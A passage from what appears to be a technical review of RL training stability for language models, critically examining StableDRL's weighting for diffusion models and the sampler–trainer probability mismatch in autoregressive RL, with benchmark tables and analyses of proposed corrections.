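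The bound also depends on the individual gradients, which can be very large. In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an average gradient norm of 3,232 when their loss included every token the model had to predict. The average fell to 8 when they left out tokens with a predicted probability below 0.2. They explain that tokens with almost no probability dominate the loss. This can happen even when every importance ratio is 1, so StableDRL's weights would not prevent it.

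Self-normalization has a cost in bias. Suppose the behavior policy gave answers A and B with equal probability, while the current policy gives A 80 percent of the time. The exact ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A trainer samples two answers and uses the weights to estimate the current probability of A:

| Sample | Chance | Estimate, dividing by 2 | Estimate, dividing by the sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
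| A and A | 25% | 1.6 | 1 |
| One of each | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B and B | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Ordinary weighting is correct on average, but self-normalization pulls the estimate back toward the behavior policy's 50 percent. With groups of eight, the average estimate rises to 0.77, so this bias shrinks as groups get larger. Adding more prompts does not reduce it, because each group is normalized separately. Clipping also adds bias, since an answer that has truly become ten times as likely gets a weight of only six. These are modest drawbacks for a diffusion model, because noisy ratios had already made the correction unreliable, with average weights of 7 or more in the earlier examples.

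StableDRL also lacks one of PPO's safeguards. PPO stops reinforcing a good answer once its probability has risen by 20 percent. If a good answer has become three times as likely, StableDRL with ε = 5 gives it a weight of 3 before normalization, and so reinforces it more strongly than a good answer whose probability has not changed. The LLaDA runs use only two inner updates per batch, so this can happen just once before the trainer samples new rollouts.

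### What does a threshold of 5 limit?

With ε = 5, the lower limit 1 − ε is −4, so only the upper limit of 6 has an effect. This weakens the protection against outliers, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter after normalization. If noise gives seven rollouts a ratio of 0.01 and leaves the eighth at 1, the eighth gets 93 percent of the weight without approaching the upper limit. With ε = 0.2, no rollout in a group of eight could get more than 18 percent.

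The computation in the paper makes the threshold harder to interpret. Exponentiating a log-ratio above about 88 overflows in 32-bit arithmetic, so StableDRL works with logarithms throughout:

ℓⱼ = clip(ELBO_current − ELBO_behavior, log(1 − ε), log(1 + ε))

αⱼ = exp( ℓⱼ − log Σ exp(ℓₖ) )

The second line is a softmax, the usual way to turn a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It gives the same αⱼ as before. But at the paper's default setting, ε = 5, the lower limit in the first line is the logarithm of −4, which does not exist, so the software must compute something different from the printed formula.

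A clipping threshold set in log space could explain how the plotted StableDRL weights reach 40. The settings for SDAR-8B, the block diffusion model, list the threshold as "5.0 (log-space)", which means an upper limit of e⁵, or about 148, on the ratio. (The accompanying text calls the limit asymmetric but gives no lower value.) However, the settings for LLaDA list 5.0 without mentioning log space, and the main text defines the limit as 1 + ε.

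In the group of eight, the outlier's share would be 46 percent with a limit of 6 and 95 percent with a limit of 148.

Zhong and colleagues tested thresholds of 1, 5, 100 and 1,000 for up to about 800 steps. The table lists their results alongside the effective sample size each threshold would give in large samples if the log-noise were normal with a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | Result | Limit and effective sample size if the threshold applies to the ratio | Limit and effective sample size if it applies to the log-ratio |
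|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stable, slower | 2, 65% | 2.7, 65% |
| 5 | stable, highest reward | 6, 47% | 148, 11% |
| 100 | sudden collapse | 101, 13% | effectively none, 1.8% |
| 1,000 | sudden collapse | 1,001, 4% | effectively none, 1.8% |

Under either reading, the runs with looser limits collapsed. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that extreme weights do damage, because only the limit changed. No run used a limit between 5 and 100, so the results don't show the limit at which collapse begins.

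If the LLaDA threshold applies to the ratio, the SDAR runs had a looser limit than a LLaDA run that collapsed. They may have stayed stable despite this because SDAR generates text in blocks of four tokens, each conditioned on the finished text of all earlier blocks. Random masking can then change the context much less, which should make the ELBO estimate less noisy.

### Counting spikes

To compare training runs, Zhong and colleagues use the spike rate, the share of steps whose gradient norm is more than 30 percent above the average of the previous 50. Because the measure is relative, it can miss large gradients that follow other large ones. After one gradient of 100 times the usual norm, the average is about 3 times its usual value for the next 50 steps, so a gradient of 3.8 times the usual norm doesn't count as a spike. The measure also counts some ordinary variation as spikes. If gradient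 norms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 percent of their mean, about 16 percent of steps count.

The figure that shows the collapsed GRPO and clipping-only runs also includes a StableDRL run, in which the spike rate and spike threshold stayed low while the reward rose over about 1,000 steps. All three runs trained every weight of the model.

The figure is weak evidence of what clipping adds to GRPO, because the GRPO run used a different task and different settings. The comparison between clipping alone and StableDRL is much better controlled, since both runs used the same task, framework and clipping threshold. It supports the claim that self-normalization matters, though Zhong and colleagues report no repeats with other random seeds.

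### Removing one change at a time

An ablation tested both parts of the method. Without clipping, training failed quickly, and the researchers stopped the run once the collapse looked unrecoverable. Without self-normalization, training lasted longer, but the reward eventually collapsed too. The full method kept improving for about 900 steps.

The early failure without clipping is consistent with the calculation for the group of eight. In that example, self-normalization alone keeps the update at a normal size but leaves 99 percent of the weight on one wrong answer, so the update's direction is useless.

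It is unclear which task the ablation used, because the text says Countdown and the caption says GSM8K. The reward scale does not match either task, since the ablation's rewards lie between about 1.2 and 2.0 while the other plots for both tasks stay below 1. Comparing the three runs is still informative if they all used the same task, but the description is not enough to reproduce them.

### The stress test

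Zhong and colleagues also tested StableDRL and SPG in the GSM8K experiment where they inflated the ratios of 70 percent of the rollouts. StableDRL reached the highest final reward under normal conditions and did only slightly worse with inflated ratios. ESPO collapsed in both conditions, and its gradient norms had a long tail above 1,000.

This test is easier for StableDRL than it looks. In a group of eight, 70 percent rounds up to six rollouts. If inflation pushes all six ratios past the limit, each gets a weight of 6, while the other two stay near 1. After normalization, each inflated rollout has about 16 percent of the weight and each of the others has just under 3 percent. The effective sample size is 6.6 out of 8, compared with 3.9 when there is only one outlier. Inflating a single bad rollout in each group would therefore be a harder test, even though it would add far less noise overall.

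SPG collapsed under both conditions, which is more surprising because it computes no importance ratio that could be inflated. Zhong and colleagues attribute the collapse to off-policy bias, an error that comes from reusing rollouts without a correction and builds up as the policy drifts.

StableDRL uses SPG's gradients, so comparing normal runs of the two methods comes close to testing the weights alone. But reused rollouts can explain SPG's collapse only if the policy changes considerably between inner updates. If it barely changed, accurate ratios would all be close to 1, and StableDRL's update would be almost the same as SPG's. A run with one inner update per batch would test this explanation, because every rollout would come from the current policy. If SPG still collapsed, reused rollouts could not be the reason. The paper also reports a collapse with the ratio fixed at 1, which raises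 the same question of whether reused rollouts are the cause.

### Scores on LLaDA

For the main comparison, Zhong and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 256-token responses and tested it at lengths of 128, 256 and 512. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the three lengths.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
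| wd1 | 79.7 | 35.8 | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| SPG | 83.0 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| StableDRL | 84.2 | 41.8 | 83.5 | 91.5 |

StableDRL has the best average on every task, by 1.2 to 2.5 points over the strongest baseline, but it does not lead at every length. On Sudoku it leads at none, with ESPO scoring higher at 128 tokens and SPG at 256 and 512. StableDRL's clearest gain is on MATH500 at 256 tokens, where it scores 45.2 percent against 40.0 for SPG and 39.0 for ESPO. With 500 problems, a score in this range has a standard error of about 2.2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

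The comparison also combines the effect of StableDRL's rollout weights with the effect of training more parameters. StableDRL trains all the model's parameters, while ESPO and SPG, according to Zhong and colleagues, rely on LoRA or early stopping to avoid instability. Full training could raise the scores by itself. Making it possible is arguably the purpose of a stable method, but a StableDRL run with LoRA would show how much of the lead comes from the rollout weights.

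In the ICML abstract, Zhong and colleagues call StableDRL the first method to enable stable, full-parameter reinforcement learning for diffusion models. This seems to conflict with ESPO's stable full-parameter runs on coding tasks. But ESPO collapsed on GSM8K, and StableDRL's stability could also depend on the task.

Zhong and colleagues write that they followed the evaluation protocols of ESPO and SPG, but these differ, which further complicates comparison with the baselines. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) notes that ESPO's evaluation puts one solved example in the Sudoku prompt and generates one token per step on GSM8K and MATH500. SPG's evaluation uses three solved Sudoku puzzles, according to *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026). The ESPO score that Zhong and colleagues report for Sudoku at 256 tokens, 84.7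 percent, matches the one ESPO's developers published, so it probably comes from the developers' evaluation rather than a rerun.

Even the starting model's score depends on the setup. He et al. measured 83.4 percent on GSM8K for LLaDA before reinforcement learning, at 256 tokens, while the StableDRL table lists 77.2 percent. This 6-point gap is five times StableDRL's average lead over SPG on the same task.

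### Scores on a block diffusion model

Applying the method to SDAR-8B required a faster way to estimate the ELBO. The model generates one block at a time, so each block's estimate must use the finished text of earlier blocks without revealing the block's own text. Estimating each block separately would take 64 passes for a 256-token response in blocks of four. Zhong and colleagues instead use a single pass over an input of twice the length, which contains a clean copy and a masked copy of the response. An attention mask, which they call staircase attention, lets each masked block attend only to the clean blocks before it and its own masked tokens.

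The main baseline, TraDo, comes from TraceRL, the method in Wang et al.'s *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*. The table gives percent accuracy for static sampling, which fills in tokens on a fixed schedule, and dynamic sampling, which fills in every token whose probability passes a threshold.

| Method | MATH500, static | MATH500, dynamic | GSM8K, static | GSM8K, dynamic | AIME 2024, static | AIME 2024, dynamic |
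|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR-8B | 75.4 | 70.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| TraDo | 78.5 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| StableDRL | 79.2 | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

With static sampling, the lead on GSM8K and MATH500 is below one point. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so scores of 16.7 and 13.3 percent correspond to five and four correct answers. The "25.6%" improvement on AIME in the ICML abstract matches the relative difference between these scores, a difference of one problem. The abstract's 6 percent gain on MATH500 also matches a relative increase, from 39.5 to 41.8 percent on LLaDA. The 2.8-point gain on MATH500 with dynamic sampling is somewhat better evidence, but it still comes from a single comparison.

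### Reruns and later use

The most useful outside test comes from Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Block-R1*, a benchmark covering seven reinforcement-learning algorithms for diffusion models. They chose StableDRL as their default because of its robust performance and trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct with it on separate tasks. They used the same 256 tokens, 128 passes and blocks of 32 as the original runs, and tested with no solved examples in the prompt.

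| Task | Original: before → after | *Block-R1*: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.2 → 86.2 | 76.2 → 81.4 |
| Countdown | 16.8 → 84.4 | 16.8 → 59.0 |
| Sudoku | 27.7 → 92.4 | 7.8 → 25.4 |

StableDRL improved the model on all three tasks, but by much less than in the original paper. Solved examples in the prompt could account for much of the difference on Sudoku, where the starting scores are far apart. They are less likely to explain the gap on Countdown, where the starting scores agree but the scores after training differ by 25 points. Different training lengths or settings could be responsible.

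The rerun provides little evidence about stability, because Jiang and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint. A model that peaked and then collapsed would score the same as one that stayed at its peak. One of their results shows a limit of the method. When they trained on all their tasks together with a fixed block size, even the best checkpoint scored 57.2 percent on GSM8K, well below the untrained model. Choosing a suitable block size for each training example raised the score to 80.7 percent. They attribute the low score to conflicting block sizes, a problem that bounded weights do not address.

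Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, used the StableDRL framework to train SDAR models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 160 cycles of sampling and training. Because their experiments compare ways of computing advantages, the results show that other researchers can build on the framework but do not test its clipping. They too selected the best checkpoints. The smaller model reached 9.6 percent accuracy on AIME 2024 with their modified advantages, compared with 3.9 percent with ordinary GRPO advantages.

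He et al. reran ESPO, TraceRL, d1 and Coupled-GRPO under one protocol but did not include StableDRL. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), lists StableDRL beside the other methods, with 92.4 percent on GSM8K and 79.2 percent on MATH500. Those scores come from SDAR-8B, while d1, wd1 and others in the table started from LLaDA. SDAR-8B already scored 91.1 and 75.4 percent before any reinforcement learning, so most of StableDRL's apparent lead comes from the choice of model. On LLaDA, StableDRL's best scores were 86.3 percent on GSM8K and 45.2 percent on MATH500.

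## The same feedback in autoregressive models: mismatch between sampling and training software

The importance ratio can be inaccurate in autoregressive models too, even though the probability of a response is an exact product of token probabilities and doesn't have to be estimated as it does in diffusion models. In practice, one program samples the rollouts and another computes the gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same text under the same weights. In several published runs, this training-inference mismatch grew during training, and the reward collapsed at about the same time.

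### Why the programs disagree

Trainers usually sample with a program built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with one built for training, such as FSDP or Megatron. These programs do the same additions in different orders and round as they go. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Most programs add in higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

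The order of the additions can also depend on the batch size, so even a single program may give the same text different probabilities in different batches. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. The two programs almost agreed on most other tokens in the sentence.

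Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to this mismatch because a small rounding error can change which experts process a token. *Every Step Evolves* (Ling Team, Inclusion AI, 2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, describes the problem as particularly pronounced in such models. Sampling in a coarser number format makes the mismatch worse. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that, with 8-bit sampling and 16-bit training, it was more severe in larger mixture-of-experts models.

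Unlikely tokens have the largest errors in log-probability. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on this error that is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The bound has this form because a small change in a token's score, the number the model converts into a probability, changes the log-probability by 1 − p times as much. An error of 0.1 in the score shifts the log-probability by 0.001 when p is 0.99 and by 0.099 when p is 0.01.

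### Mismatch and staleness in one ratio

The full importance ratio compares the current policy, as the trainer computes it, with the behavior policy, as the sampler computed it. It splits into two factors:

mismatch factor = (old weights in the trainer) / (old weights in the sampler)

staleness factor = (current weights in the trainer) / (old weights in the trainer)

Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.48. After an update, the trainer gives it 0.54. The mismatch factor is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, the staleness factor is 0.54/0.48 = 1.125, and the full ratio is their product, 1.08.

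This split resembles the one in diffusion models, with mismatch in place of estimation noise and staleness in place of policy drift. But the mismatch factor averages exactly 1 over rollouts, because the sampler draws tokens from its own probabilities. Mismatch therefore can't raise the average weight to 7 or 90, as estimation noise could in the earlier examples.

Many trainers also leave the mismatch factor out of the weight. With a method called recomputation, the trainer computes the old probabilities itself and uses only the staleness factor. At the first inner update, the computed ratio is then exactly 1, however much the two programs disagree, so the mismatch can't produce a huge weight despite GRPO's missing cap. The mismatch still biases the gradient, because the trainer treats the sampler's tokens as if its own policy had produced them. The alternative, called bypass, keeps the full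 ratio by using the sampler's reported probabilities in the denominator.

### How small errors add up

The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If each token's log-ratio has an independent error with standard deviation 0.01, the error in the sum over n tokens has standard deviation 0.01 × √n. The table shows the effective sample size if these summed errors are normally distributed.

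| Response length in tokens | Standard deviation of the log-ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 65,536 | 2.56 | 0.14% |

The last length is the limit the Ling Team set for Ring-1T's reasoning training. At that length, an error of about 1 percent per token would make whole-response ratios almost useless.

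*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result. For a response of n tokens, the variance of the whole-response ratio is at most of the order of (1 + χ²)ⁿ, where χ² is the largest variance of a single token's ratio. With χ² = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this expression is about 2.7, which again corresponds to an effective sample size of 37 percent.

Real errors are not fully independent, since neighboring tokens share nearly all their context. Any part of the error that all tokens share grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Giving each token its own ratio avoids this accumulation but doesn't correct for how earlier errors changed the text before that token.

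### Crashes with one update per batch

Liu, Li and colleagues began studying the mismatch after four of their GRPO runs collapsed. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step had 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 prompts, which some runs used in one update and others split across four. In all four runs, the gradient norm suddenly exploded, and the usual fixes didn't help.

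In the runs with one update per batch, the computed ratio was always 1, so neither staleness nor the missing cap can explain the crash. That pointed to the mismatch as a possible cause, though one-update runs can also fail for other reasons. Liu, Li and colleagues have since limited their claims to the runs that support them and corrected several derivations and readings of figures.

The Ling Team saw gradient norms and mismatch rise rapidly together when they trained Ring-1T with ordinary GRPO. In a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Ring-mini-2.0, the reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps. Two corrections for the mismatch, including the team's own IcePop, kept training stable for the 600 steps shown.

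A growing mismatch could carry the feedback loop from one batch to the next, a link that was missing from the argument about diffusion models. Policy drift returns to zero whenever the trainer samples new rollouts, but the mismatch depends on the weights and the software. If an update changes the weights so that the two programs disagree more, the new rollouts are sampled with those weights and have the larger mismatch too.

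### A few tokens with very large errors

Averaging the mismatch between sampler and trainer over all tokens can hide large differences at a few of them. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), a report on a model that processes text, images and sound, found that one or a few tokens often triggered a collapse. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and only about 0.01 in the trainer, while the average difference for the other tokens in the same response was about 0.001.

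A token like this can also have a very large gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, use a simple formula for the squared length of the gradient with respect to the model's scores:

1 − 2p + Σq²

Here p is the probability of the sampled token, and the sum runs over the probabilities q of all possible tokens. Suppose the trainer gives one token probability 0.99 and another 0.01. The squared length is 0.0002 if the sampler picked the likely token and 1.96 if it picked the unlikely one, so the gradient is 99 times as long in the second case. This difference does not depend on the importance ratio. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, report the same imbalance in ordinary training, where the large gradients of unlikely tokens hinder learning from likely ones.

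The LongCat team describes a feedback loop in which an unlikely token gets into the training data through the mismatch, the update makes it more likely, and the sampler then produces it more often. A garbled token also makes the rest of the response unreliable. In the team's image-understanding runs, entropy, gradient norms and mismatch rose together, and the reward then declined.

This loop requires some rollouts that contain garbled tokens to still get a positive advantage. Most garbled answers are presumably wrong, and a negative advantage would make the garbled tokens less likely. The team reports a correlation between the rising curves but not how often garbled responses got a positive advantage. They found that two standard corrections delayed the growth in entropy by only a few steps.

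### Lower learning rates

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the updates affects the mismatch, which it should hardly do if the mismatch were just rounding error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with one update per batch and measured how far the two programs' log-probabilities for each response differed. The difference began to grow at around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm also rose, although the useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data.

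Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. The proposed explanation uses a standard approximation in which the expected progress from a step is proportional to the learning rate, while the penalty for gradient noise is proportional to its square. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore divides the progress per step by ten and the penalty per step by a hundred. Taking ten times as many steps then gives the same total expected progress with a tenth of the total penalty.

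Zhang and colleagues point out that the run with the lower learning rate had a sudden surge at around step 1,500 that the faster run lacked, so it did not follow the same course more slowly. This is evidence against the possibility that a lower rate only postpones the same collapse because the weights take longer to move the same distance.

Their learning-rate scheduler is a better test of the objection. It keeps the initial rate for a set period, then halves it once per period until it reaches a tenth of the initial rate. They choose the period by looking for a sudden increase in response length, which rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100.

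| Model | Length surge | Periods that worked | Period that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125, 204 | 250: later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 160 (best) | 204: accuracy declined |

Zhang and colleagues report that the 4B model became stable when trained on the schedule with a period of 204. By about step 400, its learning rates had added up to the total that the constant-rate run had reached when it collapsed, so the total alone does not seem to determine collapse. The paper's rule of setting the period to 1.8 times the surge step comes from these two models, so the exact factor may not apply to others.

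They also prove an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the response length. One factor of length comes from adding up the tokens' errors, and the other from the way each error changes the context for all later tokens. A response three to four times as long has a bound 9 to 16 times as large. However, the proof uses the largest error of any token. With a difference of 0.39, as in the LongCat example, the bound on the change in context reaches its maximum after three tokens and is uninformative beyond that point. The quadratic growth describes small errors spread across a response better than it describes a few extreme ones.

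The same experiments gave less support to other explanations. A run on a quarter of the data collapsed later than the run on all of it, so repeated exposure to the same problems is an unlikely cause. A run in FP16, a number format with finer rounding than BF16, collapsed much like the BF16 run.

It is still unclear how large updates increase the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy updates push the weights into regions where the output is very sensitive to small changes, which would amplify rounding errors. They didn't measure this sensitivity, and they call the connection an open question. The evidence is mixed for a simpler explanation, that the policy becomes less certain and so samples more unlikely tokens, which have larger errors. Entropy rose in the LongCat runs, which fits this explanation, but in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the stable runs had higher entropy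 than the ones that collapsed.

### Less gradient variance, less mismatch

*The Optimal Token Baseline*, also an ICML 2026 paper, offers a way to reduce gradient noise without lowering the learning rate. GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, counts every rollout equally, even though rollouts with long gradients contribute far more noise. The method therefore uses a weighted average:

Bₜ = Σ(reward × Wₜ) / ΣWₜ

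The weight Wₜ is the sum of a rollout's squared gradient lengths up to token t. Computing these lengths exactly would need a separate backward pass for every token, so the method approximates each squared length as 1 − 2p + Σq².

Suppose one of four rollouts is right. Its weight at some token is 30, and each of the wrong ones has a weight of 10. The ordinary baseline is 0.25, while the weighted one is 30/60 = 0.5. The quantity that the method minimizes, ΣW × (reward − baseline)², falls from 18.75 to 15. The right answer's advantage shrinks from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces the influence of the rollout with the longest gradients. (This quantity stands in for the full gradient variance, which would be too expensive to minimize.)

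On Qwen3-8B-Base with one update per batch, Li and colleagues saw high gradient variance before the surge in gradient norm. Their baseline kept the norm stable, and the KL divergence between the sampler's and trainer's policies stayed small, even though it doesn't correct the mismatch. Its best score on AIME 2025 was 30.3 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for GRPO. A group of four rollouts did about as well as a group of 32, with roughly two thirds fewer generated tokens.

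They conclude that gradient variance is an independent cause of instability, and that reducing it also limits the mismatch. Variance rose first, which supports their conclusion. But response length also stayed steady with the new baseline, and shorter responses accumulate less mismatch. A stable run may also have a small mismatch because nothing else has gone wrong. Comparing the mismatch on a fixed set of texts at several points before the collapse would make the result easier to interpret.

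### Ring-1T's compounding theorem

*Every Step Evolves* includes a theorem about how the mismatch can grow from step to step. It measures the mismatch by δ, the KL divergence from the sampler's policy to the trainer's at the same weights, and assumes a plain gradient step of size μ. The update g has two parts. One part, g\*, is the gradient the trainer would get from rollouts of its own policy, and the other, b, is the bias from using the sampler's rollouts. The proof makes four assumptions:

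- **A1.** δ changes smoothly with the weights, with a smoothness constant L.
- **A2.** The bias points toward a larger mismatch: ∇δ · b ≥ cδ for some positive c.
- **A3.** The unbiased part changes the mismatch by a limited amount: |∇δ · g\*| ≤ M.
- **A4.** The update has a length of at most G.

Smoothness gives a lower bound on the mismatch after one step:

new δ ≥ δ + μ(∇δ · g\*) + μ(∇δ · b) − Lμ²G²/2

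Replacing the two products with their worst cases gives

new δ ≥ (1 + cμ)δ − κμ

where κ is M plus an allowance for the last term. Once δ reaches 2κ/c, it grows by a factor of at least 1 + cμ/2 at every step. Below that threshold, the theorem allows the mismatch to stay the same or shrink. The short version in the main text leaves the threshold out and refers only to "certain conditions".

Without assumption A2, the term cδ disappears and the rest of the proof gives no reason for the mismatch to grow. A2 states that a larger mismatch produces a stronger push toward an even larger one, which is the feedback that the theorem is meant to explain.

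The proportion in A2 is plausible. When δ is small, the two policies are close, so the length of the bias b is at most a constant times √δ. The slope ∇δ is similarly limited, because a smooth quantity that can't go below zero must flatten out as it approaches zero. Their product is therefore at most proportional to δ. A2 also assumes a direction for the bias, but the Ling Team reports no measurement of it. If the bias were at right angles to ∇δ, or pointed the other way, the mismatch would not compound.

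The theorem also doesn't predict how fast a collapse would develop. With Ring-1T's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, c would have to be about 7,000 for the guaranteed growth to double the mismatch in 100 steps. AdamW would change this calculation, since its steps are not proportional to the gradient. The theorem doesn't cover gradient spikes or the reward either.

An advantage of this theorem over Zhong and colleagues' is that new rollouts don't reset its central quantity. But Zhong and colleagues derive a push toward more drift from the angle between two gradients, while this theorem assumes one in A2.

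### Removing the mismatch

Correlated curves can't show whether the mismatch causes a collapse or results from it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports the experiment that comes closest to settling this. The paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program that matches the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer and fixes the order of additions regardless of batch size. This makes sampling slower, so VeXact is intended mainly as a reference for diagnosis.

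The first comparison of VeXact with vLLM used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes one update per batch and uses no importance ratio. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

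This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse, because the researchers changed only the sampling program's numerics. Like wd1's collapse, it also shows that gradients can explode without an importance ratio. Bitwise matching is possible with other groups' software too. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the vLLM and TorchTitan teams had already demonstrated it on the 1.7-billion-parameter model in 2025.

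In GRPO runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. The large gradient spike came only after the early decline, so the spike can't have started that decline. With bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 without any comparable spike in the loss.

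The early decline under recomputation was also hard to see in the usual statistics. KL estimates between the current and old policies stayed close to those of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps. The researchers found the difference by separating tokens with positive advantages from those with negative ones. Recomputation shifted the negative group's contribution to the loss more than the positive group's. Unlike random noise, a systematic difference like this doesn't average out over many updates.

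Bypass uses the correct denominator, so its failure needs another explanation. The researchers argue that the optimizer improves the trainer's version of the policy, but some of the improvement doesn't carry over to the sampler's. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3 percent of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so even an exact update normally moves some of them the wrong way. The test is hard to interpret without knowing how it handled this interference. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, also argue that the sampler's policy is the one that training should improve.

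### Is the problem noise or bias?

*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* puts the blame on bias. It starts from the fact that the trainer averages over the sampler's tokens instead of its own. If X is a token's contribution to the objective and ρ is the mismatch factor, then

average of X under the sampler = average of X under the trainer + Cov(X, 1/ρ)

Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If A contributes 1 and B contributes 0, the true average is 0.5, but the average over sampled tokens is 0.6. The extra 0.1 is the covariance. The paper calls optimizing this extra term objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, and argues that it pushes the model toward a larger mismatch.

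The formula shows where the bias comes from but not why the bias should widen the mismatch. During an update, ρ is fixed and depends only on the old weights, so the optimizer can't raise the covariance by making ρ more variable. Any growth has to be a side effect of changing X, so the argument has the same gap as assumption A2 in the Ring-1T theorem.

The paper tests the idea with four experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using four updates per batch. It measures the mismatch as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens in a step.

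1. **Correcting the objective.** The researchers compared GRPO with and without truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the mismatch factor up to a limit. This leaves the two programs' numerics alone, yet the mismatch grew much more slowly and validation scores improved.
2. **Changing the clipping.** They set GRPO's upper clipping range to 0.2, 0.24 or 0.28. Tighter clipping, which should make training more cautious, went with faster growth in the mismatch.
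3. **Clipping whole responses.** They ran GSPO, an algorithm that clips one ratio per response. It clipped 8 to 15 percent of its data, compared with less than 0.4 percent of tokens in the other runs, but the mismatch showed no abnormal growth.
4. **Adding distortions.** Since GSPO was stable, they deliberately distorted its token weights to see what would reproduce the growth. They conclude that certain kinds of distortion can increase the mismatch.

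The first experiment supports the direction A2 assumes, because removing part of the bias slowed the growth. But it doesn't separate the effects of bias and noise. A token with a probability of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer gets a weight of 0.025, so the correction also nearly removes one of the largest gradients in the batch.

The clipping results are harder to explain by noise alone, since tighter clipping should limit extreme updates. They are also harder to interpret, because a higher clipping range changes the policy in other ways by letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster. GSPO and GRPO differ in the ratio they use as well as in what they clip.

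The Optimal Token Baseline is an imperfect test of noise, because a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only when the samples come from the policy itself. When another program generates the samples, changing the baseline changes the gradient's bias as well as its variance.

The learning rate is a better way to distinguish bias from noise. In Zhang and colleagues' approximation, the main effect of a bias is proportional to the learning rate, and so is progress. If bias were the cause, a lower rate would slow the damage and the learning equally, and the model would collapse after the same total movement. Their run with a scheduled learning rate became stable instead, which favors noise, at least in dense models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The early decline in the VeXact comparison favors bias, because no gradient spike set it off.

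## Corrections for the mismatch in autoregressive models

Trainers can correct for the mismatch by changing how much each token or response counts in the update, or they can reduce it by making the two programs agree more closely. Reweighting the tokens or responses takes less engineering, but the disagreement remains and can keep growing.

### Truncated and masked weights

The most direct correction multiplies each gradient by the mismatch factor k, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's at the same weights. A few tokens can have enormous factors, so trainers limit them in one of two ways:

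truncated importance sampling: weight = min(k, C)

masked importance sampling: weight = k if k ≤ C, otherwise 0

With C = 3, a factor of 2 gives a weight of 2 under both rules. A factor of 50 gives a weight of 3 under truncation and 0 under masking.

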